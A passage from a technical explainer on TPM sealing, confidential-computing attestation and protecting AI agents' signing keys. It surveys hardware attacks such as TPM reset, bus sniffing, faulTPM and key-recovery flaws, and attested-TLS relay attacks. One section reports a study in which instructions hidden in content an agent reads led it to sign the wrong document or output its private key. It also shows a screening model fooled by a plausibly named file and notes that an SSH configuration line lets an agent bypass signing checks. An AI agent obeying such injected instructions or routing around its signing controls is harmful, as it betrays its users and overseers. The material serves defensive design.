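Both exchanges can also hide the machine's identity from the certifier. The machine sends several genuine endorsement certificates along with its own, and the certifier encrypts the same data to all of them.

### Sealing a database password

Agents also need secrets that someone else chose, such as an API key or a database password. A TPM can seal such a secret with a policy, a set of conditions that must hold before the TPM releases it.

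Take a support agent on a Linux server whose database password is sealed to PCR 7, which records the secure boot settings, and PCR 11, which records the unified kernel image. In slightly simplified form, the TPM stores this hash with the password:

**policy = H(0 ‖ "check PCRs" ‖ {7, 11} ‖ H(PCR 7 ‖ PCR 11))**

When the agent's software asks for the password, the TPM reads its own registers and repeats the calculation. Software can't supply false values.

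Then the server installs a kernel update. The new image changes PCR 11, so the hashes no longer match and the agent can't reach its database. PCR 7 hasn't changed, because both kernels were verified with the same certificate, but the TPM can't distinguish a security update from an attacker's kernel. The administrator could have predicted the new value and resealed the password before restarting, but would have to do this on every server for every update.

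A signed policy avoids the repetition by sealing the password to a public key instead of a fixed PCR 11 value:

1. The people who build the kernel image calculate its PCR 11 value and the policy hash for that value. They sign the hash and ship the signature with the image.
2. At boot, the TPM checks PCR 11 and calculates the policy hash for the current value.
3. The server's software gives the TPM the signature. If it is valid for that hash, the TPM replaces the hash with p = H(0 ‖ "authorized by" ‖ public key).
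4. The TPM checks PCR 7 and calculates H(p ‖ "check PCRs" ‖ {7} ‖ H(PCR 7)), which must match the policy stored with the password.

The final hash doesn't contain PCR 11, so it stays the same for every kernel with a valid signature. PCR 11 can't include the signature, because that would change the value the signature approves. *Notes on secure boot, FDE and TPM2 on GNU/Linux systems* explains that PCR 11 covers every section of the image except the one that holds the signature.

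| What the server boots | Policy with fixed values | Signed policy for PCR 11, fixed value for PCR 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The original kernel | Releases the password | Releases the password |
| The updated kernel | Refuses | Releases the password |
| An attacker's kernel, with secure boot off | Refuses | Refuses |
| The updated kernel, after a change to the list of banned boot programs | Refuses | Refuses, because PCR 7 has changed |

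The last row is a reason to keep a recovery copy of the password somewhere else.

Old signatures remain valid. systemd's manual describes the secret as bound to the set of kernels for which someone can provide signatures, and that set still includes a kernel from last year with a known flaw. An attacker who can restart the server with the old kernel may be able to exploit the flaw and obtain the password. Sealing the password again under a new signing key doesn't help if the attacker kept a copy of the old sealed file, so the administrator should also change the password.

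Who holds the signing key also matters. openSUSE's *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (2026) describes a disk-encryption setup in which the machine can keep the private key on its own encrypted disk and approve its own kernel updates. This is convenient, but malware with administrator rights could read the key and approve its own kernel. systemd's tool can instead output the policy hash for someone to sign on another machine, which is safer for a server where an agent can run commands as administrator.

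Once the TPM releases a password, the password is ordinary data in memory, and malware that starts later can copy it. The malware may also be able to get the password from the TPM again, because starting a program doesn't change PCR 7 or 11. If the database accepts public-key logins, the administrator can instead attach the same PCR policy to a signing key. The TPM then signs with the key only after an approved boot and never releases it.

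### Keys from an enclave's identity

An SGX enclave doesn't need a TPM to seal data. It executes an instruction called EGETKEY, and the processor calculates a key from a secret in its own circuitry and the enclave's identity:

**sealing key = KDF(processor secret, MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER, product ID, version, other settings)**

The enclave uses this key to encrypt its data and gives the result to the operating system for storage. After a restart, the same enclave on the same processor gets the same key.

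A key based on MRENCLAVE becomes unavailable after the enclave is updated. A key based on MRSIGNER remains available to later versions from the same developer, but also to any other enclave the developer signs with the same product ID and a high enough version number. Costan and Devadas explain that an enclave can request keys for its own version or earlier ones, but not later ones.

Suppose version 3 of an agent's signing component has a security flaw. Version 4 can request version 3's key, decrypt the agent's private key and re-encrypt it under version 4's key, which version 3 can't obtain. But the host may have kept the old encrypted file and can still load version 3 to decrypt it. After a serious flaw, the developer should therefore replace the agent's private key instead of only moving it to the new version.

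The host can also give an enclave an outdated sealed file, because sealing doesn't show whether data is current. This is harmless for a key that never changes, but if an agent seals a running total of its spending, the host could reset that total to an earlier value.

The processor always includes the debug setting when it calculates a key, so a debug enclave, whose memory the host can read, can't obtain a production enclave's keys. The processor also includes a value set by the computer's firmware. An owner who erases this value before selling the machine makes any leftover enclave data unreadable.

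SEV-SNP can also derive a key from a chip secret and the launch digest, but a key tied to one chip is of little use if the cloud restarts the virtual machine on another server. On both TDX and SEV-SNP, an outside key service can instead release a key once the virtual machine has proved its measurements. Ganesan uses this method for cloud agents. After an update, the service only needs a new reference value. However, the service has a copy of the key, which an intruder there could steal. To avoid this, the virtual machine can generate a new key in protected memory at each start and ask the service to certify only the public half.

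### Misusing a key without stealing it

An attacker who copies a private key can use it from anywhere until the service revokes it, while one who can't copy it has to keep control of the agent or the machine for as long as the misuse lasts. Even brief misuse can have lasting effects. A malicious software release signed with the key stays signed after the malware is gone, and one login may be enough for the attacker to add their own key to the account.

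Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured how much protection the hardware gives by itself. They gave agents tools for signing files with a key in a hardware keystore, and attacked them with a template from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides instructions in content an agent reads. The hidden instructions were to sign the wrong file or reveal the private key. Sambrook and Sovio also told the three models to follow all instructions, so that the models' own caution would interfere less with the test.

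| Attacker's goal | Successes without the defenses | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|
| Have the agent sign a different document | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 |
| Have it sign a malicious file before its main task | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Have it output the private key | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 |
| All attacks | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

For the two signing attacks, the key stayed in the keystore and only the checks around it were turned off. The attacks still worked because the keystore couldn't distinguish a request the user wanted from one that a hostile email had suggested. For the third attack, the undefended agent had its key in an ordinary file. Moving the key into the keystore was enough to stop that attack because there was no longer a file to read.

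To stop the signing attacks, the operator registers the hash of the approved document before the agent reads anything. A program in front of the keystore then rejects requests to sign anything else. The zeros in the first two rows follow from this rule, because a different document has a different hash.

The operator can't register a hash for a document that doesn't exist yet, such as a bug fix the agent has yet to write, so a person has to approve the signature. Sambrook and Sovio tested this rule with false tool descriptions that directed the agent to the wrong file. Without the rule, the attack succeeded in 86.7% of trials on one model and 100% on another. With it, the rate fell to zero on both. But the approval requests in these attacks timed out without anyone reviewing them, and in the tests of legitimate work the software approved requests automatically. The results show that the attacks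 reached the approval step, but they don't show whether a person would have noticed the wrong file.

A second language model screens requests first, to spare people some of these decisions. It compares the requested file with the user's instruction. When the user had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", the model blocked every attempt to substitute "appendix_b.txt" but none of 60 attempts to substitute a file named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the system's security can't depend on this filter.

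They ran the attacks on a software emulator of a keystore and used a real TPM for compatibility tests and timings. An RSA signature took the TPM about 341 milliseconds, or 1,343 from a cold start, compared with about 1 millisecond on the emulator once it was running. When 20 agents shared the TPM, requests took 31 seconds on average and 67 of 100 failed because the agents' session permits expired while they waited. The TPM is fast enough to sign occasional releases but far too slow to sign every API call.

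### Limiting where the agent can sign in

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design published in November 2026 and not yet built, gives the agent a short-lived access token at each login. The token is tied to the agent's key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Every call that uses a credential still needs a signature from the authenticator, so a TPM as slow as the one Sambrook and Sovio tested would delay each call.

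Ganesan's design is based on passkeys, the key pairs people use to sign in to websites without a password. With a passkey, the browser determines which site the signature is for, so a convincing fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. In Ganesan's design, the agent runtime does this instead, taking the destination from the live encrypted connection and including it in the signed message. The model can ask to sign in, but it can't choose the destination in that message. Each agent also has a separate key for each service, so if a hostile page sends it to the attacker's server, it has no key to use there.

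A person sets the agent's limits in a signed statement called a mandate. It lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. People can sign it with the passkeys they already have, because the passkey signs the mandate's hash in place of the random challenge a website normally sends. The authenticator checks the mandate before every signature. If an action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's own device, and the approval covers only that request. An agent can pass work to another agent only if its mandate allows this, and the second agent must have the same or narrower limits.

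Ganesan compared the design with five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. Ganesan did not test these judgments, and some are optimistic. In a 2025 attack on users of the Nx build tool, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan expects that with the design, the malware would have found no credentials on disk. But the design protects only the agent's credentials, so developers would still have lost any ordinary tokens they kept for their own work.

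In the GitHub incident, where a malicious issue led an agent to publish private code, a mandate restricted to certain repositories would have limited the damage. But it wouldn't have prevented the leak if the task required access to both the private repository and the public one.

The two designs cover different attacks:

| Attack | Hardware-bound key alone | Sambrook and Sovio | Ganesan |
|---|---|---|---|
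| Malware copies the key | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A hostile page tricks the agent into signing in for the attacker | Possible | Not covered, as the design is for signing documents | Stopped, because the signature names the destination |
| A hostile page has the agent sign the wrong document | Possible | Stopped if the operator registered a hash; otherwise a person decides | A person decides, if the mandate requires approval |
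| A hostile page has the agent misuse a permitted action | Possible | Limits on which tools it can use and how often it can sign | Possible within the mandate |
| Malware in the same user account requests a signature | Possible | Needs the agent's session, and the document checks still apply | Refused if the system can tell which program is asking |
| Malware takes over the operating system | Possible | Not covered | Not covered |

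Both designs leave the hardest cases to a person, and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. Registering a hash in advance avoids this problem for documents that already exist. For other work, the operator can ask for approval only for actions that would be hard to undo, such as publishing a package.

These checks also work only if the agent has no other way to reach the key. Sambrook and Sovio show that one line of SSH configuration lets Git use a hardware key directly. An agent that can run shell commands and has access to that configuration can sign a commit without going through the checks. They therefore recommend giving people and agents separate keys and keeping that configuration off any machine the agent can reach.

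## Checking the evidence before releasing a secret

An agent in a confidential virtual machine often starts without its database password and has to ask a key service for it. Before sending the password, the key service, or a verifier working for it, should go through the machine's evidence in this order:

1. Send a new random nonce and require it in the evidence. Otherwise an attacker can save evidence from a healthy machine and present it after tampering with the machine.
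2. Check the signature and follow its certificates up to the hardware's maker. Otherwise anyone can write false evidence in software.
3. Check that nobody has revoked those certificates and that the platform has its security patches. Otherwise an attacker can use a key already known to be stolen, or exploit a flaw that the maker has already fixed.
4. Reject debug mode. Otherwise the host can read the memory of a machine with perfect measurements.
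5. Replay the event log against the signed registers. Otherwise a tampered machine can send a clean log alongside its genuine quote.
6. Compare the measurements with reference values. Otherwise an attacker can run a password-stealing program on genuine hardware and present genuine evidence of it.
7. Confirm that the evidence contains the public key that will protect the secret, or a hash of it. Otherwise an attacker can pass along evidence from someone else's healthy machine and receive the secret under their own key.
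8. Only then send the secret, encrypted so that nobody without the matching private key can read it.

The nonce has to come from the verifier's side. Sardar (2026) notes in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that a machine that picks its own nonce can prepare evidence while it is healthy and use it later. A predictable nonce is just as bad. Keylime's verifier used a hardcoded nonce, which, according to Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, meant that someone with root access to a monitored machine could stockpile valid TPM quotes and replay them.

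Bugs in a verifier can also undo step 7. Cocos AI is a platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. In August 2026 its developers disclosed that its verifier for AMD machines could accept evidence in which the field for the key was empty or missing, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) record in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

### Who signs, and what "UpToDate" means

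A TPM signs its quotes with an attestation key, and a certifier vouches for that key after checking the TPM maker's endorsement certificate.

On Intel machines, the processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave supplied by Intel, checks the report and signs it with its own attestation key. The signed report is called a quote. Each platform has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) that certifies the attestation key, and Intel issues the PCK's certificate. Because the quoting enclave runs in SGX, TDX needs SGX switched on, as Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* notes. Since Intel is phasing out SGX, later processors will need another way to sign TDX quotes.

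AMD's security processor signs its reports directly, with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). It calculates this key from secrets in the chip and its firmware version. An intermediate AMD key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate one. A firmware update gives the chip a new VCEK, and a chip with old firmware can't produce the key for the new version.

The verifier also needs to check whether the platform has a known flaw. Intel publishes signed lists of the security versions of its processor firmware and other components, with a status for each combination. The best status, "UpToDate", means the platform's version numbers meet the latest requirements on the list the verifier used. If that list is an old copy, a machine can count as "UpToDate" even though it lacks a fix Intel has since released. With AMD, the verifier sets its own minimum versions.

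An "UpToDate" status gives the verifier no information about the customer's kernel or agent, or about who can open the server. It also doesn't rule out a stolen attestation key. *TEE.fail*, a 2025 attack, used such a key to forge a quote with nonsensical measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the quote still verified as "UpToDate". No microcode update can fix the weakness that exposed the key, so Intel has no higher version to require in its list.

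Lesser statuses require a decision about whether to release the secret. Refusing every machine with a missing patch cuts off healthy agents while the cloud provider is still installing it, but allowing a grace period gives attackers the same period to exploit the flaw. A few days' grace may be reasonable for a database password if the flaw is hard to exploit, but it probably isn't for a key that signs software releases.

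### Where reference values come from

An agent's owner can calculate reference values for anything they build, such as the agent's container or a unified kernel image. Firmware is harder because its values have to come from the computer's maker or the cloud provider. A server can contain firmware from several suppliers, each with its own updates, and many suppliers publish no measurements. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay by a supporter of the technology, describes an attestation infrastructure that "does not work at scale".

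Many verifiers use reference values copied from a machine that its owner believes to be healthy. This detects later changes, but if someone had already tampered with that machine's firmware, the verifier will approve the tampered version on every machine it checks and reject the genuine one.

When no reference value exists, the verifier has no basis for reporting a pass or a fail. A draft standard that Sokolov uses gives this case its own verdict, "none", in addition to "affirming", "warning" and "contraindicated". A key service shouldn't treat "none" as approval.

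A signed reference value shows which binary the supplier intended to ship, but a review of the source code applies to that binary only if the build is reproducible. Publishing the source of Google's virtual firmware wouldn't be enough to reproduce the binary, because Google's internal build tools differ from those of edk2, the open-source project the firmware is based on, and edk2's own builds don't always produce the same bytes.

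A supplier could also sign a malicious build for one customer and show everybody else a clean one. Public logs address this risk. Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices, in an append-only log, and the devices will communicate only with servers whose measurements appear in that log. Apple could still publish a malicious build, but the log would keep a permanent record that researchers could examine. A log is much more useful when builds are reproducible, because researchers can then compare each entry with source code.

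### Diverting an attested connection

The evidence and the secret usually travel over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. A TLS handshake, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. The client sends a random nonce and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server sends its half, and both sides calculate the same shared secret.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the conversation so far with the matching private key.
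4. Both sides derive the keys that will encrypt the application's data.

Attested TLS adds hardware evidence to this exchange. The server often puts the evidence and a new public key in a self-signed certificate. An ordinary certificate lets the client check that the server belongs to, say, example.com. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard had dropped this check, so the client learned which software the server ran but not whose server it was.

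This makes a diversion attack possible. The attacker first extracts the attestation key from one processor anywhere in the world, then redirects the client's connection to a machine of their own. They use the stolen key to forge evidence that contains the approved measurements and that machine's TLS key. The signature chain is genuine, and every check in the list above can succeed until the maker revokes the key. Choosing a well-guarded data centre doesn't protect the customer, because the attacker can use a key from any machine that Intel or AMD still vouches for.

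Requiring an ordinary certificate as well would make this attack much harder, because the attacker would also need the service's long-term private key or a certificate issued by mistake.

### The seven binding methods

In a relay attack, the attacker passes the client's challenge to a genuine TEE and presents the TEE's answer as their own, so they don't need to forge evidence. They can also forward the client's requests to the genuine service, so that the replies look normal while the attacker reads everything.

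In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven values that a server could put in its evidence to prevent relay attacks in intra-handshake attestation, where the TEE signs its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven values prevented relay attacks.

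| Value in the evidence | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, an AI service for WhatsApp, in its earlier design |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce from the client | No product identified |
| 3. The early exporter, a value calculated from the client's first message | No product identified |
| 4. The server's public key | No product identified |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product identified |
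| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, and Meta's updated design |
| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard, since withdrawn |

None of these values depends on the secret that the client and server share. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet define three levels of binding. The evidence depends on the shared secret at level 1, on the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake at level 2, and on the key that encrypts the application's data at level 3. Each level implies the ones below it. None of the seven methods reached level 1. Level 3 appears impossible during the handshake, because the application key depends on messages that the server sends after the evidence.

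The attack is easier when the evidence contains only the client's TLS nonce, because the attacker can copy the nonce into their own connection to a genuine TEE and doesn't need a stolen key. Meta's earlier design had this weakness. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, who work on Cocos AI, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed the design at length without finding the relay attack.

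When the evidence includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Cocos AI creates a new key inside the TEE for each connection, so the attacker has to extract it very quickly. A software bug could leak the key, or a faulty random number generator could make it predictable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return poor random numbers while reporting success. The evidence would still be valid, because it identifies the key without showing how the machine created it.

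NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers this second, harder attack on Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel, and lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists it as needing local access and a complex attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues note that Heartbleed had the same score, but that 2014 flaw was easier to exploit because it let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. An attacker who can read a TLS key from a TEE's memory may be able to read the agent's secrets there too.

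They also use the scores to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores aren't enough to establish this, because *TEE.fail* has no CVE number or score, since it is a physical attack. The stronger argument is that anyone using attested TLS expects the attestation to help when a server's key leaks, and in these designs it didn't.

### Replies and fixes

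Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the finding. They replied that the attacker must first break the TEE's memory isolation, but agreed that a design shouldn't depend entirely on that one protection. Oina and Miladinovic describe the fix in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. From version 0.9.0, the client and server complete an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake before the client sends its nonce. The server then puts this value in its evidence:

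**binding = H(server's public key ‖ exporter(label, nonce))**

The exporter is a TLS function that calculates a value from the connection's secrets. The client calculates the value for its own connection and compares the two. A relay attacker has one connection to the client and another to the TEE, with different secrets, so the values won't match even if the attacker has the server's private key.

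This is post-handshake attestation, although Oina and Miladinovic discuss it as an advance in intra-handshake attestation. Sardar recommends the same approach and knows of no attack on it, but in April 2026 a formal proof of its security was still in progress.

By September 2026, the affected projects had responded as follows, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues:

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
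| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March and two more, both critical, in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Archived in July |
| Privasys, which makes software for attested connections | Moved to post-handshake attestation in September |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July, but the researchers still consider it vulnerable |
| Meta's Private Processing | Changed its design, but the researchers still consider it vulnerable |

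With post-handshake attestation, the encrypted connection opens before the client has checked anything, so an application could use it too early. At a November 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this. His question is in the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* working group, which is developing a standard for attested connections.

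*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, a system that runs outside the application and holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. The evidence covers the server's half of the key exchange, so an attacker who substitutes their own half fails the check, and one who forwards the genuine half can't calculate the shared secret. Existing applications and certificates need no changes.

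*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting the TEE first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and then using that secret to authenticate the connection. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells a product that works this way. The method can prevent relay attacks if the verifier encrypts the secret to a key in the evidence. However, an attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge evidence for the first step and receive the secret like any approved machine, so Van Lare overstates the protection by writing that the method makes diversion impossible.

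### Whose machine is it?

A quote shows that a processor is genuine and what software is on it, but not where the processor is. Anyone can download Google's published firmware and start it on their own TDX server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that the resulting evidence looks the same as evidence from Google's data centre. The location matters because Google has guards and access controls, while the owner of a private server can attach an interposer undisturbed.

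Some clouds already provide evidence of who operates the machine. AWS signs Nitro evidence itself, and Azure's virtual TPM has a certificate chain that leads to Microsoft. For ordinary TDX quotes, Intel has proposed the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. It works in three steps:

1. The owner collects each server's Platform Instance ID, an identifier that also appears in Intel's certificate for that server's PCK.
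2. The owner signs a statement that the platform with this ID belongs to it.
3. The verifier reads the ID from the evidence, finds the matching statement, checks the owner's signature and decides whether the customer accepts that owner.

This would stop the diversion attack if the stolen key came from a machine outside the approved owner's fleet. Intel's certificate ties the key to that machine's ID, and the attacker can't replace it with the ID of a Google server. But if the key came from one of Google's servers, the forged evidence would pass until Google withdrew its endorsement or Intel revoked the key. Resetting a server to its factory state gives it a new ID, so the old endorsement no longer applies. The endorsement identifies the server's owner but doesn't show which country the server is in, which matters to a customer whose data has to stay in one place.

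Intel has released only part of POE. The format was still a draft on July 23, 2026, when Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) of Intel published *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. On Intel's forum, the moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a POE Generator, which extracts the IDs that an owner would sign. Creating the signed endorsements is a further step. Verifiers also have to obtain endorsements separately from the quotes, though Intel has described a later version that would include them in the quotes.

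*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found no equivalent announced for AMD. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an endorsement by the operating organisation that would work across different TEEs. The paper argues that this would prevent relay attacks as well as diversion, provided the evidence includes session data such as the server's certificate and the organisation can keep physical attackers out. The endorsement wouldn't help if a software bug leaked the server's TLS key.

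Until endorsements are widely available, a customer can ask the cloud provider for the IDs of its Intel platforms or AMD chips and accept evidence only from those. The provider has to send the list over a channel that an attacker can't tamper with, and update the list whenever it replaces a server.

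## Attacks on the TPM and its keys

A verifier that accepts a TPM's quote assumes that the PCRs record what the machine really started and that nobody outside the TPM has its keys. Researchers have broken both assumptions. What an attacker has to reach depends on the type of TPM:

| Type | Where it runs | What an attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chip, also called a discrete TPM | A tamper-resistant chip on the motherboard | The wires to the processor, or the chip's reset signal |
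| Firmware TPM | A security processor inside the main processor, which keeps the TPM's encrypted state on a flash chip outside it | The security processor or the flash chip |
| Virtual TPM | Software on a cloud host or inside a confidential virtual machine | The software that runs it, usually without touching the hardware |

Some attacks ignore these differences because they exploit mistakes in the TPM's cryptography or in code that several manufacturers share.

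### Reading a disk key from the wires

A TPM on a separate chip sends data to the processor over wires on the motherboard. With BitLocker's default settings, the TPM releases the disk key at every boot if the PCRs match their expected values, and the key crosses those wires unencrypted. Someone who steals the laptop can switch it on and record the key from the wires.

Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico* describes the best-known demonstration. Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 Seconds* (2024) adds that the laptop was ten years old, that an unused connector exposed the wires, and that a thief would still have to take the drive or copy its data. Newer machines usually require more work, but NVISO chose a Dell business laptop for its demonstration in *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) because it considered the design typical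 of corporate machines with separate TPMs. Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* calls the weakness inherent in separate chips.

A thief who taps the wires gets only what the TPM releases, which would include an agent's sealed database password when the TPM unseals it. A login key that stays in the TPM would not be exposed this way.

The TPM standard includes encrypted sessions as a defence. The software and the TPM agree on a key and use it to encrypt secrets sent over the wires between them. According to NVISO, Microsoft doesn't use these sessions for BitLocker.

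### Resetting the chip and replaying a good boot

The TPM and the processor should only reset together, but on many motherboards an attacker can reset a TPM that is a separate chip without resetting the processor. Bernhard Kauer discovered a version of this attack in 2004 and published it in 2007.

Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) showed in *Not Discrete Enough* that the TPM reset attack still works on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop running Windows 11. They started their own Linux system, reset the TPM while Linux was running, and extended the PCRs with the measurements of a normal Windows boot. They took most of these measurements from the machine's event log and calculated the rest from a certificate that Microsoft publishes. The TPM then released the disk key. The attack needed a jumper cable and less than ten minutes with each machine.

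Encrypted sessions don't prevent this, because the attacker's system can open its own session. A firmware password that blocks other boot disks doesn't help much, since a thief can often clear it. A PIN stops the attack if the TPM requires it in addition to the right PCR values.

On some Intel machines, software can trigger the reset without anyone opening the case. *TPM GPIO fail* attributes this to boot firmware that lets later software control the TPM's reset signal. Malicious firmware could even erase and forge the measurement that Boot Guard takes before any firmware runs. Fixing the flaw requires a firmware update from the computer's maker. In January 2025, *GPIO locking is broken on Kaby Lake and possibly other platforms* (Kukri, 2025) reported that many boards running coreboot were still vulnerable and that coreboot's setting for locking the signal didn't work.

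A reset also undermines attestation, because malware with administrator rights on such a machine could replay the measurements of a clean boot and have the real TPM sign a fresh quote of them.

An interposer can do similar damage by changing measurements on their way to the chip, as NCC Group's *TPM Genie* demonstrated. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from May, proposes a defence for servers:

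1. The processor derives a key from a secret in its own hardware and the measurements of its early firmware.
2. The firmware uses this key to open an authenticated session with the TPM. If a command goes missing, it makes the key unusable.
3. The processor also records the identity of the TPM at the other end, so a remote verifier can tell whether an attacker diverted the real measurements to a second TPM.

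According to the draft, some servers already have programmable chips between the processor and the TPM, and an intruder might take over those chips remotely. The defence needs suitable processors and firmware, so it won't protect most machines already in use.

### Extracting everything from a firmware TPM

A firmware TPM has no exposed wires to the processor, but its secrets are only as safe as the security processor that runs it. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) attacked AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors by briefly lowering the supply voltage while the security processor was checking its firmware. The fault made the security processor accept altered firmware, which let the researchers recover the secret that protects the TPM's stored state.

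The equipment cost under $200, and the first attack on a machine took two to three hours. After that, an attacker could read the TPM's current state in about 15 minutes without repeating the voltage fault. Someone who attacked a laptop before delivery could therefore return later and read the keys its owner had added.

This is much worse than losing one disk key, because the attacker can decrypt every key and secret that the TPM protects, whatever PCR values or PIN their policies require. The attacker could then use an agent's login key on any computer. Jacob and colleagues concluded that firmware updates couldn't fix the affected processors, so a new key created on the same machine would be open to the same attack.

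The protection a PIN adds depends on the disk-encryption software. BitLocker uses the PIN to encrypt the disk key as well as to unlock the TPM, so the attacker still has to guess it. A graphics card can make about 1,000 guesses per second, so trying every four-digit PIN takes about ten seconds. When Jacob and colleagues examined systemd's disk-encryption tool, it left the PIN check entirely to the TPM, so the attacker didn't need to guess the PIN at all.

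### Resetting the count of wrong PINs

A short PIN is safe only if the TPM limits guesses. Windows normally sets the limit at 32 wrong attempts, after which the TPM allows one more every ten minutes, or every two hours on some machines. A firmware TPM stores the count of wrong attempts on the flash chip. An attacker can't edit the encrypted count but may be able to save an old copy and restore it after each batch of guesses.

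Some flash chips have a counter that can only go up, which lets the processor recognise an old copy. In November 2026, Werling, Prein and colleagues (*Hello Again*) defeated this protection on two laptops by placing a cheap interposer between the processor and the flash chip. The AMD laptop never checked that the counter had gone up, so the interposer could block the increase. On the Intel laptop, a voltage fault made the flash chip leak the key that authenticates its counter, which let the interposer forge the counter's replies. Two AMD desktops had no such counter, so restoring the old copy was enough.

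The attack shortens the time needed to try every PIN:

| PIN | With one guess every ten minutes | With the count reset |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits, Windows Hello sign-in | 69 days | 40 hours |
| 6 digits, Windows Hello sign-in | 19 years | 168 days |
| 6 digits, BitLocker | 19 years | 20 days |
| 8 digits, BitLocker | 1,903 years | 6 years |

With the right PIN, the attacker can unlock the disk or use the keys behind Windows Hello, including those for company logins, but can't extract the TPM's keys. None of the manufacturers committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft said it would raise its recommended minimum PIN length for Windows Hello to six digits. Werling and colleagues think AMD could fix its part in firmware by reading the counter back after each increase, as Intel does.

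A longer PIN with letters helps more. Trying every combination of eight lowercase letters and digits would take about 157,000 years at the speed of the BitLocker attack. Even after a full compromise of the TPM like *faulTPM*, it would take one graphics card about 89 years. Both figures assume the user picks the characters at random.

### Recovering a key from its signatures

Many TPM keys use the signature method ECDSA. To sign a message with hash h, the TPM picks a secret random number k, calculates r from it, and then calculates:

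**s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n**

Here d is the private key and n is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key:

**d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n**

*TPM-FAIL* (2019) recovered keys from Intel's firmware TPM and a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics. Both signed slightly faster when k, the secret random number generated for each signature, began with zeros. An algorithm can combine many fast signatures to find the private key, d. With full control of the operating system, the researchers recovered a key from the Intel TPM in about four minutes, using about 1,300 signatures. They also recovered a VPN server's key remotely by timing about 45,000 logins. Intel and STMicroelectronics fixed the leak with firmware updates.

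EUCLEAK, published in 2024, exploited Infineon's code for calculating k⁻¹. The time this calculation took depended on k and could be measured from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The researchers opened a YubiKey security key, recorded its emissions for a few minutes and recovered a private key after about a day of computation. Their equipment cost about €11,000. They found the same flaw in Infineon TPMs. Swissbit, which also made affected security keys, stresses in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that the attack requires expertise in electrical engineering and cryptography.

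*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that Infineon quickly patched its code. The patch helps only devices that receive it. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's security agency needed new software and recertification.

ROCA, an earlier Infineon flaw, affected how chips generated RSA keys. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. To save time, Infineon's code chose primes of a special form:

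**p = c·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)**

M is a fixed product of small primes, so only c and a vary, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. In 2017, a team led from Masaryk University showed that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone. They estimated that the computing power would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

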